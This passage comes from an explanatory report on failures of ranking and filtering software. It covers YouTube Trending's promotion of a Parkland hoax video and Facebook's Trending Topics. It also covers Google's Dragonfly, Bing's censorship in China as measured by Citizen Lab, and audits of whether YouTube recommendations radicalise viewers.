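None of these signals depends on whether a video is true. Yet by February 2018, YouTube's description of Trending already promised to avoid videos that were "misleading, clickbaity or sensational", as *YouTube still hasn't fixed its Trending problem* (The Next Web, 2018) pointed out. Deciding what is misleading takes more judgement than counting views, but YouTube had left both to software.

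### News footage as a proxy for authority

YouTube explained, "Because the video contained footage from an authoritative news source, our system misclassified it." In other words, the software treated news footage as a sign that a video could be trusted. That is probably a fair guide most of the time, but anyone can copy a news report, and the station's editors can't control the caption that person adds.

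The software may have correctly classified everything it examined. The footage came from CBS, and nothing in it was false. The false claim was in a four-word description, which made sense mainly to people who had already heard the theory about Hogg. A system that analysed only the pictures and sound would not have detected it.

Checking who uploaded the video might have been a better test. The CBS station had its own copy on YouTube, so YouTube could have distinguished the two videos by their uploaders even if the footage was identical. But this test would also have counted against a witness who filmed something newsworthy on a phone, and it would not catch an established broadcaster's mistakes.

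The uploader probably wasn't trying to fool the classifier. The New York Times interviewed the person behind the account and, in a passage that Quartz quotes, judged that the video had not risen like one designed to game YouTube's algorithms, since it had no catchy headline or famous face. The video used the old CBS footage as supposed evidence. The error resembles the causal variant of Goodhart's law, because adding CBS footage to a video doesn't make the video as reliable as CBS. After YouTube publicly explained the error, other people could add such footage deliberately to fool the classifier.

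YouTube's explanation accounts for the failure to keep the video off the list, but not for the views that carried it up. It also doesn't make clear whether the software exempted the video from a check for misleading content or classed it as news and promoted it. In 2017, after hoaxes about the Las Vegas shooting and other tragedies, YouTube had begun to favour authoritative news sources in its search results. YouTube has never said whether Trending relied on the same labels. If it did, a measure against hoaxes helped to spread one. Whether the software exempted the video or promoted it, the aim was sound but the classification failed. A list that rewards fast growth needs a good filter more than most, because a shocking falsehood can gain views as fast as anything else.

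### Visitors from other sites and suggestions in the search box

Much of the attention began outside YouTube. The Times found that links to the video had spread on the message board 4chan, on Twitter and Facebook, and in comment threads on conspiracy sites. A view counts the same whether the viewer believes the claim, despises it or is writing an article about it. The sources of the views are also ambiguous, since visitors arriving from several sites may mean that interest is broad or that one group has posted the same link in several places.

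Once the video was on the list, more people found it there, which helped keep its rank high. The published figures don't show how many views came from the list. At least 174,000 views came before Vice's first report, but nobody has said when the video joined the list, and some of the later viewers had read about it in the press. Some 4chan users celebrated the ranking as a victory.

Quartz found that typing "David Hogg" into YouTube's search box brought up suggestions such as "David Hogg actor" and "David Hogg crisis actor". A user who only wanted to know who Hogg was would have seen the accusation before any results. YouTube based these suggestions on popular searches, so people who searched for the claim to check it helped to promote it.

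On the Wednesday, the Post and BuzzFeed News searched for Hogg's name and found several videos attacking him. The Post found them near the top of the results even after the Trending video had gone. But when Quartz tried the suggested searches, it found mostly reports by CNN, NBC and others debunking the theory. YouTube admitted that its changes to search were in some cases "not working quickly enough".

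Removing one video did not remove the claim from YouTube. YouTube soon took down an InfoWars video that accused Hogg of forgetting his lines, but users reposted it several times, and Fortune (2018) found a version still up on an affiliated channel. The researcher Jonathan Albright traced what YouTube recommended to people watching "crisis actor" videos and found a network of about 9,000 videos with more than four billion views. That total includes views of harmless videos and clips from television shows, as ThinkProgress noted, and most of the viewers may never have seen a video about Parkland.

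### Logan Paul and Facebook's Trending Topics

Only weeks before, Logan Paul, a 22-year-old with 15 million subscribers, had posted a video showing the body of an apparent suicide victim in a Japanese forest, and it too had reached Trending. Paul took it down himself after 6 million views, according to the Free Speech Project's *YouTuber Logan Paul faces backlash after posting video of suicide victim*. YouTube then confirmed that the video had broken its rules on graphic content. This video had no footage from an authoritative source that could have confused a classifier. Digital Trends reported that a volunteer who flagged videos for YouTube claimed that users had flagged this one and that staff had reviewed and approved it. YouTube did not answer when BuzzFeed News asked about this. If the volunteer was right, people made the mistake, and adding human reviewers would not have been enough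 to prevent it.

Facebook's Trending Topics, a box of popular news subjects launched in 2014, is a closer parallel. Software found subjects that many people were discussing, and editors checked them against other news sources before they appeared. In May 2016, Gizmodo reported claims by former members of the team that colleagues had "routinely suppressed" news of interest to conservatives. Facebook said it had found no evidence of systematic bias, but on 26 August it dismissed the editors. The company explained in *Search FYI* that more automation would let it offer the feature in more places and require fewer individual decisions from its team.

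People still reviewed the topics, but under a much weaker rule that required them to accept any topic with three recent articles from any source, or with one recent article and five related posts. That weekend they accepted a false story that Fox News had fired the presenter Megyn Kelly for supporting Hillary Clinton, and it trended for hours on the Monday. Facebook told Engadget that the story had enough relevant articles and posts (*Facebook highlights false news story in its trending topics*, 2016). Facebook used the number of articles as a proxy for whether an event had happened, just as YouTube later used news footage as a proxy for authority, and copied material was enough to pass either test.

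The Washington Post then logged the topics shown to four accounts on working days from 31 August to 22 September. It found five fake stories and three badly inaccurate ones, or about one every two working days (*Facebook has repeatedly trended fake news since firing its human editors*, published in the Daily Herald). One was a tabloid claim that the 11 September 2001 attacks were a "controlled demolition". The true number was probably higher, because Facebook personalised the list and the Post checked it only during office hours. The Post had no matching count from before August, so it couldn't measure how many more errors got through under the new rule.

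In January 2017 Facebook changed its test for trending topics. Cathcart (2017) announced in *Continuing Our Updates to Trending* that software would count how many publishers were covering a topic, instead of relying on heavy engagement with a single post or article. This test is harder to pass by accident, though a hoax that many sites copy would still pass. Facebook removed Trending in June 2018. Hardiman (2018) wrote in *Removing Trending From Facebook* that the feature brought publishers less than 1.5% of their clicks and that users had found it less and less useful.

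### How often it happened, and what viewers believed

The Parkland case shows that a false video could meet the criteria of YouTube's software and reach the top of the list, but not how often this happened. Conspiracy videos had reached Trending before (Tubefilter, 2020), but we know only about the ones reporters noticed, and reporters are much more likely to notice a hoax about a famous teenager at number one than a false health tip at number 40. The lists that Goncalves and Ng collected contained 726,627 different videos. If only one in 10,000 had been a hoax, there would have been about 73 in three years, and a newspaper reader might have heard of two or three of them.

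The effect on beliefs is even harder to determine, because the view count includes people who watched expecting to be appalled, and nobody surveyed the viewers. Holan and Sherman (2018), in *PolitiFact's Lie of the Year*, collected mixed evidence about the wider smear campaign, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the video's few hours on Trending. A teacher at the school said friends had asked him whether Hogg was a real person. Hogg said the attacks had tripled his Twitter following in about a day. Within weeks, Florida had raised the minimum age for buying a gun to 21. Kate Starbird, who studies online rumours at the University of Washington, told Holan and Sherman that few people she spoke to had heard of "crisis actors" before Parkland and that everyone had afterwards. She attributed part of this to press coverage of the rumour, which she found hard to separate from the rumour itself.

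### What YouTube changed, and the end of the list

In March 2018, Susan Wojcicki, then YouTube's chief executive, announced text boxes that would link viewers of conspiracy videos to Wikipedia and similar sites. That July, YouTube said it would add Google News links to search and feature established outlets in its news sections. Policy staff also proposed limiting the Trending page to vetted news sources, but management turned this down, according to one anonymous source in a Bloomberg investigation that ran in the Daily Herald as *YouTube executives ignored warnings, letting toxic videos run rampant*. The source didn't know why, but recalled that YouTube wanted to increase viewing time for news videos at the time. If this account is right, the company chose to keep the page open to unvetted sources after it had seen the risk. The decision may still have been reasonable, because a list of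 only news organisations would have excluded most of what people use YouTube for, unless the limit applied only to videos about the news.

YouTube eventually put people back in the process. The later Help page describes staff in the United States and some other places as "a final filter" for safety and appropriateness. A reviewer who read the caption on the Hogg video would very likely have stopped it, though the Logan Paul case leaves some doubt.

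YouTube removed the Trending page in July 2025. It announced the decision on 10 July and set the removal for 21 July (Android Authority, *YouTube is killing its Trending page a decade after its debut*, 2025), though Goncalves and Ng date the removal to 1 July, the day after their data end. YouTube told Tubefilter (2025) that a single list of viral videos had made sense in 2015, but that trends now came from many separate fan communities. It also said that visits had fallen significantly, especially over the previous five years (Li, *YouTube removing the Trending page in favor of Charts, recommendations*). YouTube did not cite false videos as a reason, and seven years had passed since Parkland, so there is little reason to think that the Hogg video led to the page's removal.

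Separate charts for music videos, podcasts, film trailers and games replaced the Trending list. YouTube ranks its trending charts by nearly the same signals as the old list and still shows everyone in a country the same charts, but none of the four covers news. For everything else, it points viewers mainly to personalised recommendations. In 2018, anyone in the United States could open Trending and see the video that Vice and HuffPost were complaining about. If YouTube recommended a similar video to 200,000 people today, it would appear in their individual feeds, and no outsider could see from a single page that it was spreading.

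## Search engines and Chinese censorship rules

Google and Microsoft have both built search software that deliberately hides accurate information, because the Chinese government requires this of any search engine that operates in China. Unlike their Chinese competitors, both companies could have chosen to do business elsewhere.

### Google.cn, 2006 to 2010

Google launched a censored search engine for China, Google.cn, in 2006. It admitted that removing results conflicted with its mission of making information accessible, but argued that offering people in China no usable service would be worse. China already had its own search engine, Baidu, so the strength of this argument depends on how much more Google.cn showed. A filtered Google was a large gain over no search engine, but a small one if Baidu showed almost as much. If Baidu showed more, anyone looking for forbidden material was better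 off there.

Google closed the service in 2010. According to The Intercept's *Google Shut Out Privacy and Security Teams From Secret China Project*, the company said it could no longer tolerate the government's efforts to limit free speech, block websites and hack activists' Gmail accounts. Google co-founder Sergey Brin had argued internally for leaving.

### Project Dragonfly

In 2016 a few Google executives, including chief executive Sundar Pichai, began discussing a return to China. In early 2017 engineers started on a prototype code-named Dragonfly. It was a phone app that would blacklist thousands of words and phrases, including "human rights" and "Nobel Prize", and link people's searches to their phone numbers.

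The engineers also compiled their own list of websites banned in China. Google owned 265.com, a Chinese web directory that passed its visitors' searches on to Baidu. The Intercept's *Google’s Secret China Project “Effectively Ended” After Internal Confrontation* describes how engineers took sample searches from 265.com and looked at which sites Google would return for them. They then used a tool called BeaconTower to check whether China's national firewall blocked each site. They added the blocked sites, including Wikipedia and the BBC, to a list of thousands that Dragonfly would remove from its results.

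Google normally has privacy, security and legal staff review a new product before launch. Yonatan Zunger, an engineer who had been at Google for 14 years, took on Dragonfly's privacy review in January 2017. He warned that people in China could face interrogation or detention for their searches, because a Chinese partner company would run the data centres. According to Zunger, when Scott Beaumont, who led Google's business in China, heard what the reviewers planned to examine, he replied, "I don't know if I want you asking those questions." Zunger's team concluded that in China Google would have to function as part of the Communist Party's system of policing and surveillance, and could not realistically refuse government requests as it could in Europe or North America. Zunger expected to present this to Pichai, but nobody told him or the security team about the meeting, which took place in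 June 2017.

This account comes from four people who worked on the project, and only Zunger gave his name. The other three confirmed his description of Beaumont's attitude. Beaumont did not respond to The Intercept, and Google declined to answer its questions, so the account does not include the executives' version of events.

Managers told only a few hundred of Google's 88,000 employees about Dragonfly, the plan for a censored search engine for China, and warned some of them that they could lose their jobs for discussing it. The rest learned of it from the press in August 2018. About 1,400 employees then signed an internal letter asking for enough information to make ethical decisions about their work. *Google Employees Revolt Against Censored Search Engine for China* (Morris, 2018) reported that 36 employees signed a public post against the project in November. By then, Pichai had called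 Dragonfly an experiment, though staff had instructions to have it ready to launch between January and April 2019.

The privacy team also learned from the press that engineers had been using searches from 265.com. After the team confronted the managers, the engineers lost access to the data. They switched to Chinese-language searches by people in countries such as the United States and Malaysia, but these differed too much from searches made in China to be of much use. By December 2018 Google had moved several groups of engineers to other work. In July 2019 Karan Bhatia, a Google vice-president, told a US Senate committee that the company had terminated Dragonfly.

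#### Whose intention was defeated

Dragonfly's software was doing what its managers had specified, but they did not intend the leak or the cancellation. The employees who signed the November post saw the project itself as the failure. They wrote that many of them had joined Google because they understood it to be willing to "place its values above its profits".

It is hard to say how many of their colleagues agreed. The 1,400 who signed the first letter were under 2% of the workforce, though many others may have sympathised without signing. The Intercept describes a deep divide between staff who cared most about an open internet and staff who wanted Google to grow in new markets even if that meant compromising on censorship. Zunger hoped that Dragonfly might still become something valuable for ordinary people in China. People at Google therefore had different intentions for Dragonfly, and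 executives made sure that their own prevailed for more than a year by keeping reviewers out of meetings.

### Bing in China

Microsoft stayed in China when Google left. Bing launched there on 1 June 2009, three days before the twentieth anniversary of the Tiananmen Square massacre (BNN Bloomberg). It is the only major foreign search engine that people in China can reach (*Written Testimony of Dr. Emile Dirks*, 2024). This makes it the best available test of Google's 2006 argument.

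In 2014 GreatFire, a group that monitors Chinese censorship, publicised a study by a researcher using the pseudonym Xia Chu, who had compared Bing's results inside and outside China for more than 30,000 terms. Quartz's *Here's why Bing China censors this cute tank-dog* reports that Xia found 139 phrases, 324 websites and 1,593 pages that Bing blocked. Chinese search engines showed much of this material. One blocked page was an encyclopedia entry for the children's cartoon "Pleasant Goat and Big, Big Wolf", which features a small white dog with tank wheels for legs. The entry says the dog can knock people over and crush them. Xia suspected that Bing had scanned for words such as "tank" and "run over", which could refer to Tiananmen Square, and that pages usually stayed on the blacklist once listed.

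Microsoft said it removed results as narrowly as possible and promised to fix any removals that broke its own policies, according to *New research claims that Microsoft’s Bing censors heavily within China* (Hong, 2014). GreatFire's *Bing Bests Baidu Censorship* credits Bing with dropping some rules after the group got in touch.

#### How Citizen Lab detected 60,000 rules

Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, made a much larger comparison in *Missing Links* (2023). It covers eight platforms that people in China use to search: the search engines Baidu, Sogou and Bing, four social media and question-and-answer sites, and an online shop. The researchers found 60,774 rules, each a word or combination of words that triggers censorship when it appears in a query.

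A search may return nothing because it was censored or because no pages match. To tell these apart, the researchers wrote queries that would always return results unless a rule blocked them. On Bing, they searched for pages containing either the word "microsoft" or the text they were testing. Pages containing "microsoft" exist, so an empty result meant that the text had triggered a rule. Software then removed part of the text, checked whether the rest was still blocked, and repeated this until only the words needed to trigger the rule were left. The test text came from 505,903 keywords that other Chinese products were known to censor. This method would miss rules unrelated to those keywords, so there are probably more rules than the researchers found.

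Search engines in China usually respond to political queries with results only from approved sites, most of them state-approved news outlets or government pages. They seldom return an empty page. Citizen Lab calls this restriction to approved sites soft censorship, and its researchers detected it by limiting their queries to microsoft.com, a site unlikely to be on any approved list. Soft censorship is harder for users to notice than an empty page, and they have less reason to try another search engine.

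#### Fewer rules, but broader ones

Baidu had more censorship rules than Bing, but having more rules doesn't always mean restricting more searches. Baidu had 559 soft-censorship rules containing 习 (Xi), the surname of China's leader, Xi Jinping, many of them for puns or insults. Bing had only one, but it covered every query containing that character, so it restricted more searches than Baidu's 559 combined.

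Citizen Lab estimated each rule's reach by counting the web pages that contain its words. By this measure, Bing censored slightly less than Baidu overall, because Baidu had broader rules on pornography, illegal goods and other crime. Bing censored more on politics and religion. For sensitive queries in the researchers' sample, Bing used a single list of 92 approved sites, while Baidu mostly used one of two lists, with 70 and 301 sites.

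The page-count estimate may greatly exaggerate how much Bing censored. The character 习 also appears in everyday Chinese words, such as those for "study" and "habit", so an enormous number of pages contain it. Bing may have made exceptions for these words, since Citizen Lab found cases in which neighbouring characters changed whether Bing blocked a query. If it made no exceptions, it restricted even searches for "study", and its censorship was even cruder than the political examples suggest. Page counts also don't show how often people search for a term.

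Even so, the study does not support the idea that an American search engine offers people in China more political information than a Chinese one. A Microsoft spokesperson told Fox News that the company had not yet been able to analyse the findings fully and would contact the researchers.

#### Bing's translation service

Microsoft did better the next year in a study of online translators. In *Lost in Translation*, Ruo, Knockel and Reichert (2024) tested Bing's translator and four Chinese ones and found 11,634 censorship rules. Bing had about 34, compared with roughly 2,450 at Tencent and 9,450 at Youdao, and this time its rules were no broader than its competitors'. Ruo and colleagues concluded that Bing was probably the least censored popular translator available in China.

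Some readers concluded the opposite, including the Daily Cyber & Tech Digest, which told its subscribers that Bing censored translations more than the top Chinese services. This is because Baidu and Youdao leave out only the offending line or sentence when a rule is triggered, while Bing returns a blank. If a 50-sentence letter mentions Xi Jinping once, a Baidu user may lose one sentence and a Bing user loses all 50. But Bing will translate the whole of a letter that criticises the government without using any of its few keywords, while Baidu or Youdao might drop several sentences. A Bing user can also see from the blank page that something has gone wrong, whereas a missing sentence is easy to overlook.

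In March 2024 Senator Mark Warner urged Microsoft to consider withdrawing Bing from China (Gallagher, 2024, *US Senator Urges Microsoft to Pull Bing Out of China*). The tests of Bing's search engine and translator date from 2022 and 2023, and they can't show how much Bing censors now because censorship lists change constantly. In the first three months of 2023, Citizen Lab found at least 155 previously unseen rules on every platform it monitored.

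### Why companies block more than they have to

Over-blocking means removing more content than a censorship rule or law requires. It can be the cheapest policy for a company that has no wish to censor anything. Suppose that failing to remove a banned page costs a search engine 100, counting fines and the risk to its business licence, while wrongly removing a lawful page costs it 1, because its results become slightly less useful. If p is the probability that a page breaks the rules, then

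expected cost of showing the page = 100 × p

expected cost of blocking the page = 1 × (1 − p)

Blocking a page has a lower expected loss than showing it whenever 100p is greater than 1 − p, or when p is above 1/101 (about 1%). If 1,000 pages each have a 2% chance of being banned, showing them all would produce an average loss of 2,000, and blocking them all would produce an average loss of 980. The company therefore blocks them all, removing about 980 lawful pages to catch about 20 banned ones.

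Vague rules make overblocking worse. If the law defined precisely which 20 of those pages were illegal, the company could remove only those; it blocks 1,000 only because it can't tell them apart. Chinese regulations from 2020 ban content that harms the state's "reputation or interests" and tell publishers to resist "indecency, vulgarity, and kitsch", phrases that could apply to almost anything. Officials also give companies political guidance that is not in any law, and leave them to write their own lists. Earlier research cited by Citizen Lab found that two companies' lists usually have little in common, as one would expect if each company is guessing.

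Soft censorship lowers the threshold further. A user who still gets a page of results may not notice that anything is missing, so the company's loss from a wrongful block might be only 0.1. Blocking would then be worthwhile at any probability above about 0.1%.

ChinaFile's *Service-Level Censorship* explains that platforms in China generally censor by matching keywords. This method also restricts harmless searches, because a keyword can appear in text unrelated to the forbidden subject. The microblogging site Weibo restricted results for the Polish violinist Henryk Wieniawski because his name in Chinese contains the characters for "Winnie", and people mock Xi by comparing him to Winnie the Pooh. Bing restricted results for an actress who shares Xi's surname. A company could avoid such errors by writing narrower rules and having people check them, but that costs money and benefits only users,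 who seldom find out that their results were restricted.

This may be why Bing's political rules were broader than Baidu's. Microsoft might expect harsher treatment than a Chinese company for the same lapse, and one rule on Xi's surname is much less work to maintain than 559 rules. If Microsoft put the loss from a missed page at 1,000 instead of 100, its threshold would fall from 1% to 0.1%. No one outside these companies has measured such losses, and the figures here are only illustrations.

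### Missing names in North American search suggestions

Citizen Lab's *A Comparison of Search Censorship in China* found that, of the platforms it compared, only Bing limited its censorship of search results to users in mainland China. The others applied their rules to everyone. Microsoft had been less successful at keeping its censorship of search suggestions, the possible queries listed as someone types, within mainland China.

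Knockel and Ruan (2022), in *Bada Bing, Bada Boom*, tested these suggestions in December 2021 with the names of people who had well-read Wikipedia articles. They typed each name into Bing without its last letter, in full, and followed by a space. They counted a name as censored if Bing never suggested it and Bing's records showed at least 35 searches for it in the region over six months. In the English-language version for the United States, 32 names written in Chinese characters met this test, and 30 of them were politically sensitive in China. The most searched of these names was Zhang Gaoli, a former vice-premier whom the tennis player Peng Shuai had accused of sexual assault in November 2021.

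Popular searches might include many Chinese politicians, so Knockel and Ruan drew 120 comparable names that Bing did suggest. They compared the two groups using Fisher's exact test, which gives the probability of a difference at least as large as the one they found if censorship had nothing to do with politics.

| Type of name | Political among censored names | Political among comparison names | Probability by chance |
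|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese characters | 30 of 32 | 11 of 120 | 2.6 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| All names in English letters | 11 of 641 | 1 of 120 | 0.41 |
| Chinese names in English letters | 8 of 8 | 18 of 120 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ |

Readers can check the last row by hand. It covers 128 names, 26 of them political. If Bing had dropped eight names at random, the chance that all eight would be political is 26/128 × 25/127 × 24/126 and so on down to 19/121, or about one in a million.

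The middle row is inconclusive because most of the 641 missing names belonged to people in pornography, which Bing filters everywhere. The result for the smaller group is also evidence against the possibility that Bing is just bad at suggesting Chinese names in English letters, since it should then have dropped singers and athletes as well as dissidents. Knockel and Ruan ran this narrower test after the broader one had failed, which would be a reason to doubt a borderline result, but not one this strong, at one in a million.

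Bing's filters also blocked unintended names in North America. Bing never suggested Dick Cheney or Dick Van Dyke, apparently because of their first name. The missing suggestions also affected the search box in the Windows Start menu and DuckDuckGo, which uses Bing's data. According to Dirks, the political censorship abroad lasted at least eight months, from October 2021 to May 2022.

#### Rival explanations

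Fisher's test rules out chance, but it can't show how the names disappeared. Microsoft may have censored suggestions abroad to please the Chinese government, but Knockel and Ruan found no direct evidence of this. The pattern was also oddly haphazard for a deliberate policy, since the missing names changed over time and differed between the United States and Canada. Knockel and Ruan also considered whether Bing's developers, many of whom work in China, had applied Chinese norms out of habit or had failed to notice a fault that would have stood out to others.

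Names could also go missing from American suggestions without any filter outside China. Bing bases its suggestions on what people search for. If users in China avoid dangerous topics, or never see them suggested, they will search for them less, and if Bing pools data across countries, those topics could gradually disappear from American suggestions too. In some support of this, the researchers compared Bing's suggestions in 41 regional versions and found that the American ones closely resembled the Chinese ones. But this does not easily explain why "Xi Jinping" was among the missing names, since people in China have no reason to avoid searching for their own president.

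Bing's handling of punctuation is more direct evidence of a filter. Bing would suggest "president xi jinping's" but not "president xi jinping". A lack of searches can't explain that, but a filter that matches the exact name only when no apostrophe follows it would. Knockel and Ruan think Bing probably gathers more suggestions than it needs, deletes those that match forbidden patterns, and shows up to eight of the rest. They could not determine how patterns meant for China came to affect Americans.

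Microsoft replied on 17 May 2022 that it had found and fixed a misconfiguration that stopped valid suggestions from appearing. The next day the researchers typed all 366 dates of the year into the American version. Only "june fourth", the date of the Tiananmen Square massacre, produced no suggestions. If one date had failed at random, there would have been a 1 in 366 chance of it being that one. Some of the political filtering was still in place after Microsoft's fix.

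### Choice, over-compliance and accident

Executives at Google and Microsoft chose to censor. No law obliged Google to plan a return to China or Microsoft to stay there, and the executives knew the government would require them to hide pages about Tiananmen Square from people in the country.

Over-compliance is harder to prove, because outsiders can't see what officials demanded. The cartoon dog is a convincing case, since Chinese search engines showed the same page. Bing's rule on Xi's surname is probably another, because Baidu managed with narrower rules, though officials may have asked more of a foreign company. Someone at Microsoft presumably decided how broad that rule should be, even if nobody there had the actress in mind. In 2014, GreatFire asked Microsoft to publish a list of government requests, which would show where compliance ended.

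The missing suggestions in North America were most likely accidental, since Microsoft had little obvious to gain from hiding Xi Jinping's name from Americans. But this was at least the third such episode. In February 2014 GreatFire reported that Bing was censoring Chinese-language results worldwide. Microsoft said that an error had displayed a false removal notice and that the results were unaltered. GreatFire's *No error here* disputes this with examples. Some are weak, because a Chinese-language search can differ from an English one for many reasons, but one search returned only a notice that Bing had removed the results under Chinese law. In June 2021 Bing showed no images in the United States for "tank man", the protester who stood in front of a column of tanks near Tiananmen Square. Microsoft blamed "accidental human error".

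Each episode may have been an accident, but after the first two Microsoft knew that its Chinese filters could affect people elsewhere and kept running the system anyway. Knockel and Ruan saw two ways to prevent this. Microsoft could stop censoring in China, which would probably end Bing's business there, or run Chinese search as a completely separate operation, much as it had recently done with its professional network, LinkedIn.

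## Audits of what deployed systems recommend

Researchers outside a company can rarely change its ranking software or read its logs, so they audit the system by using it themselves or recording how other people use it. *Open Platform Field Experiments* (Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues, 2026) describes such methods as workarounds for this lack of access, each with its own trade-offs. These trade-offs help explain why audits of YouTube seemed for years to contradict one another about whether the site radicalised its viewers.

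### Separating the software from its users

What people watch depends on both what a site offers and what they pick. The cheapest way to study what a site offers is to use artificial accounts, often called sock puppets. A program opens YouTube, plays videos that the researchers chose and records what the site recommends next. The researchers control what each account watches, so they can compare accounts that differ only in their viewing history. But the researchers invent the accounts' tastes, and most of these programs click on whatever the site suggests, which few people do.

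Panels record what real people do online. In the simplest panels, a market-research firm logs the address of every page its volunteers visit, so the log omits videos that YouTube recommended but the viewer ignored. A browser extension can fill that gap by saving a copy of each page, including the recommendations. Neither method shows what the same person would have watched without recommendations. *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data* (2015) gives the example of a shopper who looks at winter gloves on Amazon and clicks on a recommended hat, but who might have searched for a hat anyway. Simple counts of such clicks had put recommenders' share of website activity at 10% to 30%, which is probably too high. The same objection applies to YouTube's often-quoted figure that recommendations drive 70% of watch time, if the company counted the same way.

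*Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2023) combined the two approaches. Four bots watched the same 60 videos that a real person had watched, in the same order, so that YouTube had the same record of each bot. One bot then continued with the person's next 60 videos, while the other three chose only from YouTube's recommendations. Because the bots started with the same history, differences in history can't explain any later difference in what they watched. But the real person was also using YouTube's recommendations, so the comparison doesn't show what that person would have watched on a site without recommendations.

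### Movement towards extreme channels

In 2018 the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci wrote in the New York Times that YouTube might be "one of the most powerful radicalizing instruments of the 21st century". Much of the early evidence came from individual stories. In *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube* (2019), Horta Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues looked for a wider pattern in 72 million comments on 330,925 videos from 349 channels. They studied ordinary media channels, the Alt-right, which promotes white supremacist ideas, and two milder groups. The Alt-lite denies supporting white supremacy but flirts with related conspiracy theories, and the Intellectual Dark Web is a loose set of academics and podcasters who discuss subjects such as race and IQ.

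Horta Ribeiro and colleagues followed people who had commented only on the milder channels in 2017. By 2018, about 12% of those they could still track had commented on an Alt-right video, compared with about 5% of people who had started out on media channels. The 12% leaves out everyone who stopped commenting. Of the original 1.25 million people, a little over 60,000, or about 5%, are known to have commented on an Alt-right video. Among people commenting on Alt-right videos in 2018, about 40% had earlier commented only on the milder channels.

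*Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2020) found much less movement in the desktop browsing of a panel of 309,813 Americans from 2016 to 2019. The group that watched mainly far-right channels was tiny and shrank slightly after late 2016, although far-right videos' share of all viewing time rose from 0.17% to 0.30%. In an average month, 2% of people who mainly watched "anti-woke" channels, a category that overlaps with the Intellectual Dark Web, switched to mainly watching the far right. Six percent of the far-right group switched the other way. Because the anti-woke audience grew much larger than the far-right one, these percentages could represent similar numbers of people.

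Both findings could be true if many people sampled extreme channels but few came to watch mostly those channels. The first study counted a single comment on an Alt-right video as movement, whereas the panel study counted people as having moved only if most of their political viewing changed. People who comment are also unusually engaged.

### How viewers reached extreme videos

Neither pattern shows that recommendations were responsible. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues tested that separately by collecting more than two million recommendations between May and July 2019 and simulating a user who follows them at random. Starting from an Alt-lite channel and following five of YouTube's suggested channels, the simulated user came across an Alt-right channel about once in 25 attempts. When the user followed suggested videos instead, the rate was about one in 2,000. This second figure is too high,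 because more than three-quarters of the suggested videos came from channels outside the study, and the simulation skipped them. But the recommendations were not personalised, so a viewer who liked such videos might have seen many more.

The panel study looked at the page each person had visited just before a far-right video. It was another YouTube video in 36% of cases and a page outside YouTube in 41%. Hosseinmardi and colleagues concluded that viewers were about twice as likely to arrive by some other route as from a previous video. But those other routes include YouTube's homepage, which also consists largely of personalised recommendations. With the homepage included, recommendations could account for 44% of cases. The equivalent figure for mainstream left-leaning channels is 51%, so far-right videos depended on these routes less than some ordinary news did. Far-right videos also became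 no more common towards the end of a session, although they should have if each recommendation led to something more extreme.

*Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users* (Chen, Nyhan and colleagues, 2022) examined the recommendations themselves, using a browser extension that saved the YouTube pages 1,181 Americans saw between July and December 2020. About 15% of participants watched at least one video from an "alternative" channel, a category in which Joe Rogan was the most popular, and 6% watched one from an extremist channel. Only 0.6% of participants accounted for 80% of the time spent on extremist channels. People who already subscribed to at least one extremist channel accounted for 85% of the views.

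Chen and colleagues then counted "rabbit holes", a term earlier writers had used loosely. They applied four conditions in turn, each narrowing the count.

| Condition added | Share of video visits | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| Followed a recommendation to an alternative or extremist channel | 0.17% | 7.3% |
| The new channel was of a more extreme type than the last | 0.07% | 5.4% |
| The viewer did not subscribe to that channel | 0.02% | 4.7% |
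| The viewer did not subscribe to any channel of that type | 0.01% | 3.0% |

The last two conditions remove people who had already chosen such channels, but a recommendation may have introduced them to those channels. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* makes this point about Chen and colleagues' data. Even by the strictest figure, if 3% of the site's more than 250 million American users had such an experience, that would be over 7.5 million people in under six months. Chen and colleagues treat their figures as lower bounds, partly because their extension didn't cover phones.

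### Why artificial accounts found more

*Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations* (Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues, 2023), the largest of these audits, trained 100,000 sock puppets. Each watched 30 seconds of each of 100 political videos, all from one of five positions ranging from very left to very right, and then followed up to 20 recommendations in a row. The first video on the homepage matched the account's politics 58% of the time for very-left accounts and 65.5% for very-right ones. Channels on published lists of extremist, conspiratorial and other problematic channels supplied 1.2% of the recommendations at the first step and 2.5% at the tenth. About 36% of the accounts came across at least one such channel.

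That 36% looks irreconcilable with Chen and colleagues' 3%, but much of the difference is due to how long the bots kept going. If 2% of recommendations at every step come from a problematic channel, the chance of meeting at least one in 20 steps is

1 − 0.98²⁰ = 33%

The chance is 8% for someone who follows four recommendations and stops. In the earlier panel study, 80% of YouTube sessions consisted of a single video. The real viewers could also ignore recommendations, and Chen and colleagues counted only those the viewers followed.

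The accounts' viewing histories were also unusual. News made up about 11% of viewing in the panel, but Haroon and colleagues' accounts had watched only politics, all from a single position, so YouTube had no other interests to base recommendations on. The definitions also differed: Haroon and colleagues' list of 4,150 channels included socialists and religious conservatives alongside QAnon conspiracy theorists, while Chen and colleagues used about 600 channels, almost all on the right.

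Wording also widened the apparent gap. *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer?* (Haroon, Chhabra and colleagues, 2022), an early version of the same audit, reported that YouTube directed users to "increasingly radical content". On a scale from −1 (left) to +1 (right), the right-wing videos recommended to right-wing accounts had moved from 0.78 to 0.83 over the trail. In the published version they moved from 0.77 to 0.79, and the researchers said such small shifts were unlikely to matter for democracy. Even the larger shift would be weak evidence of radicalisation, because the scale reflects which politicians and commentators a video's sharers follow on Twitter. A conventional speech that only conservatives share could score close to +1.

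### What the same viewer would have watched

Bots that replay real people's viewing histories address the problem of invented tastes. Hosseinmardi and colleagues selected 125 histories from a panel of 87,988 Americans, deliberately including many from heavy viewers of far-right channels, who are rare. In runs in early 2023, bots that followed only recommendations watched videos that were, on average, less partisan than those the real person watched. The gap was small for centrists and large for the heaviest far-right viewers. A smaller experiment with far-left viewers gave similar results.

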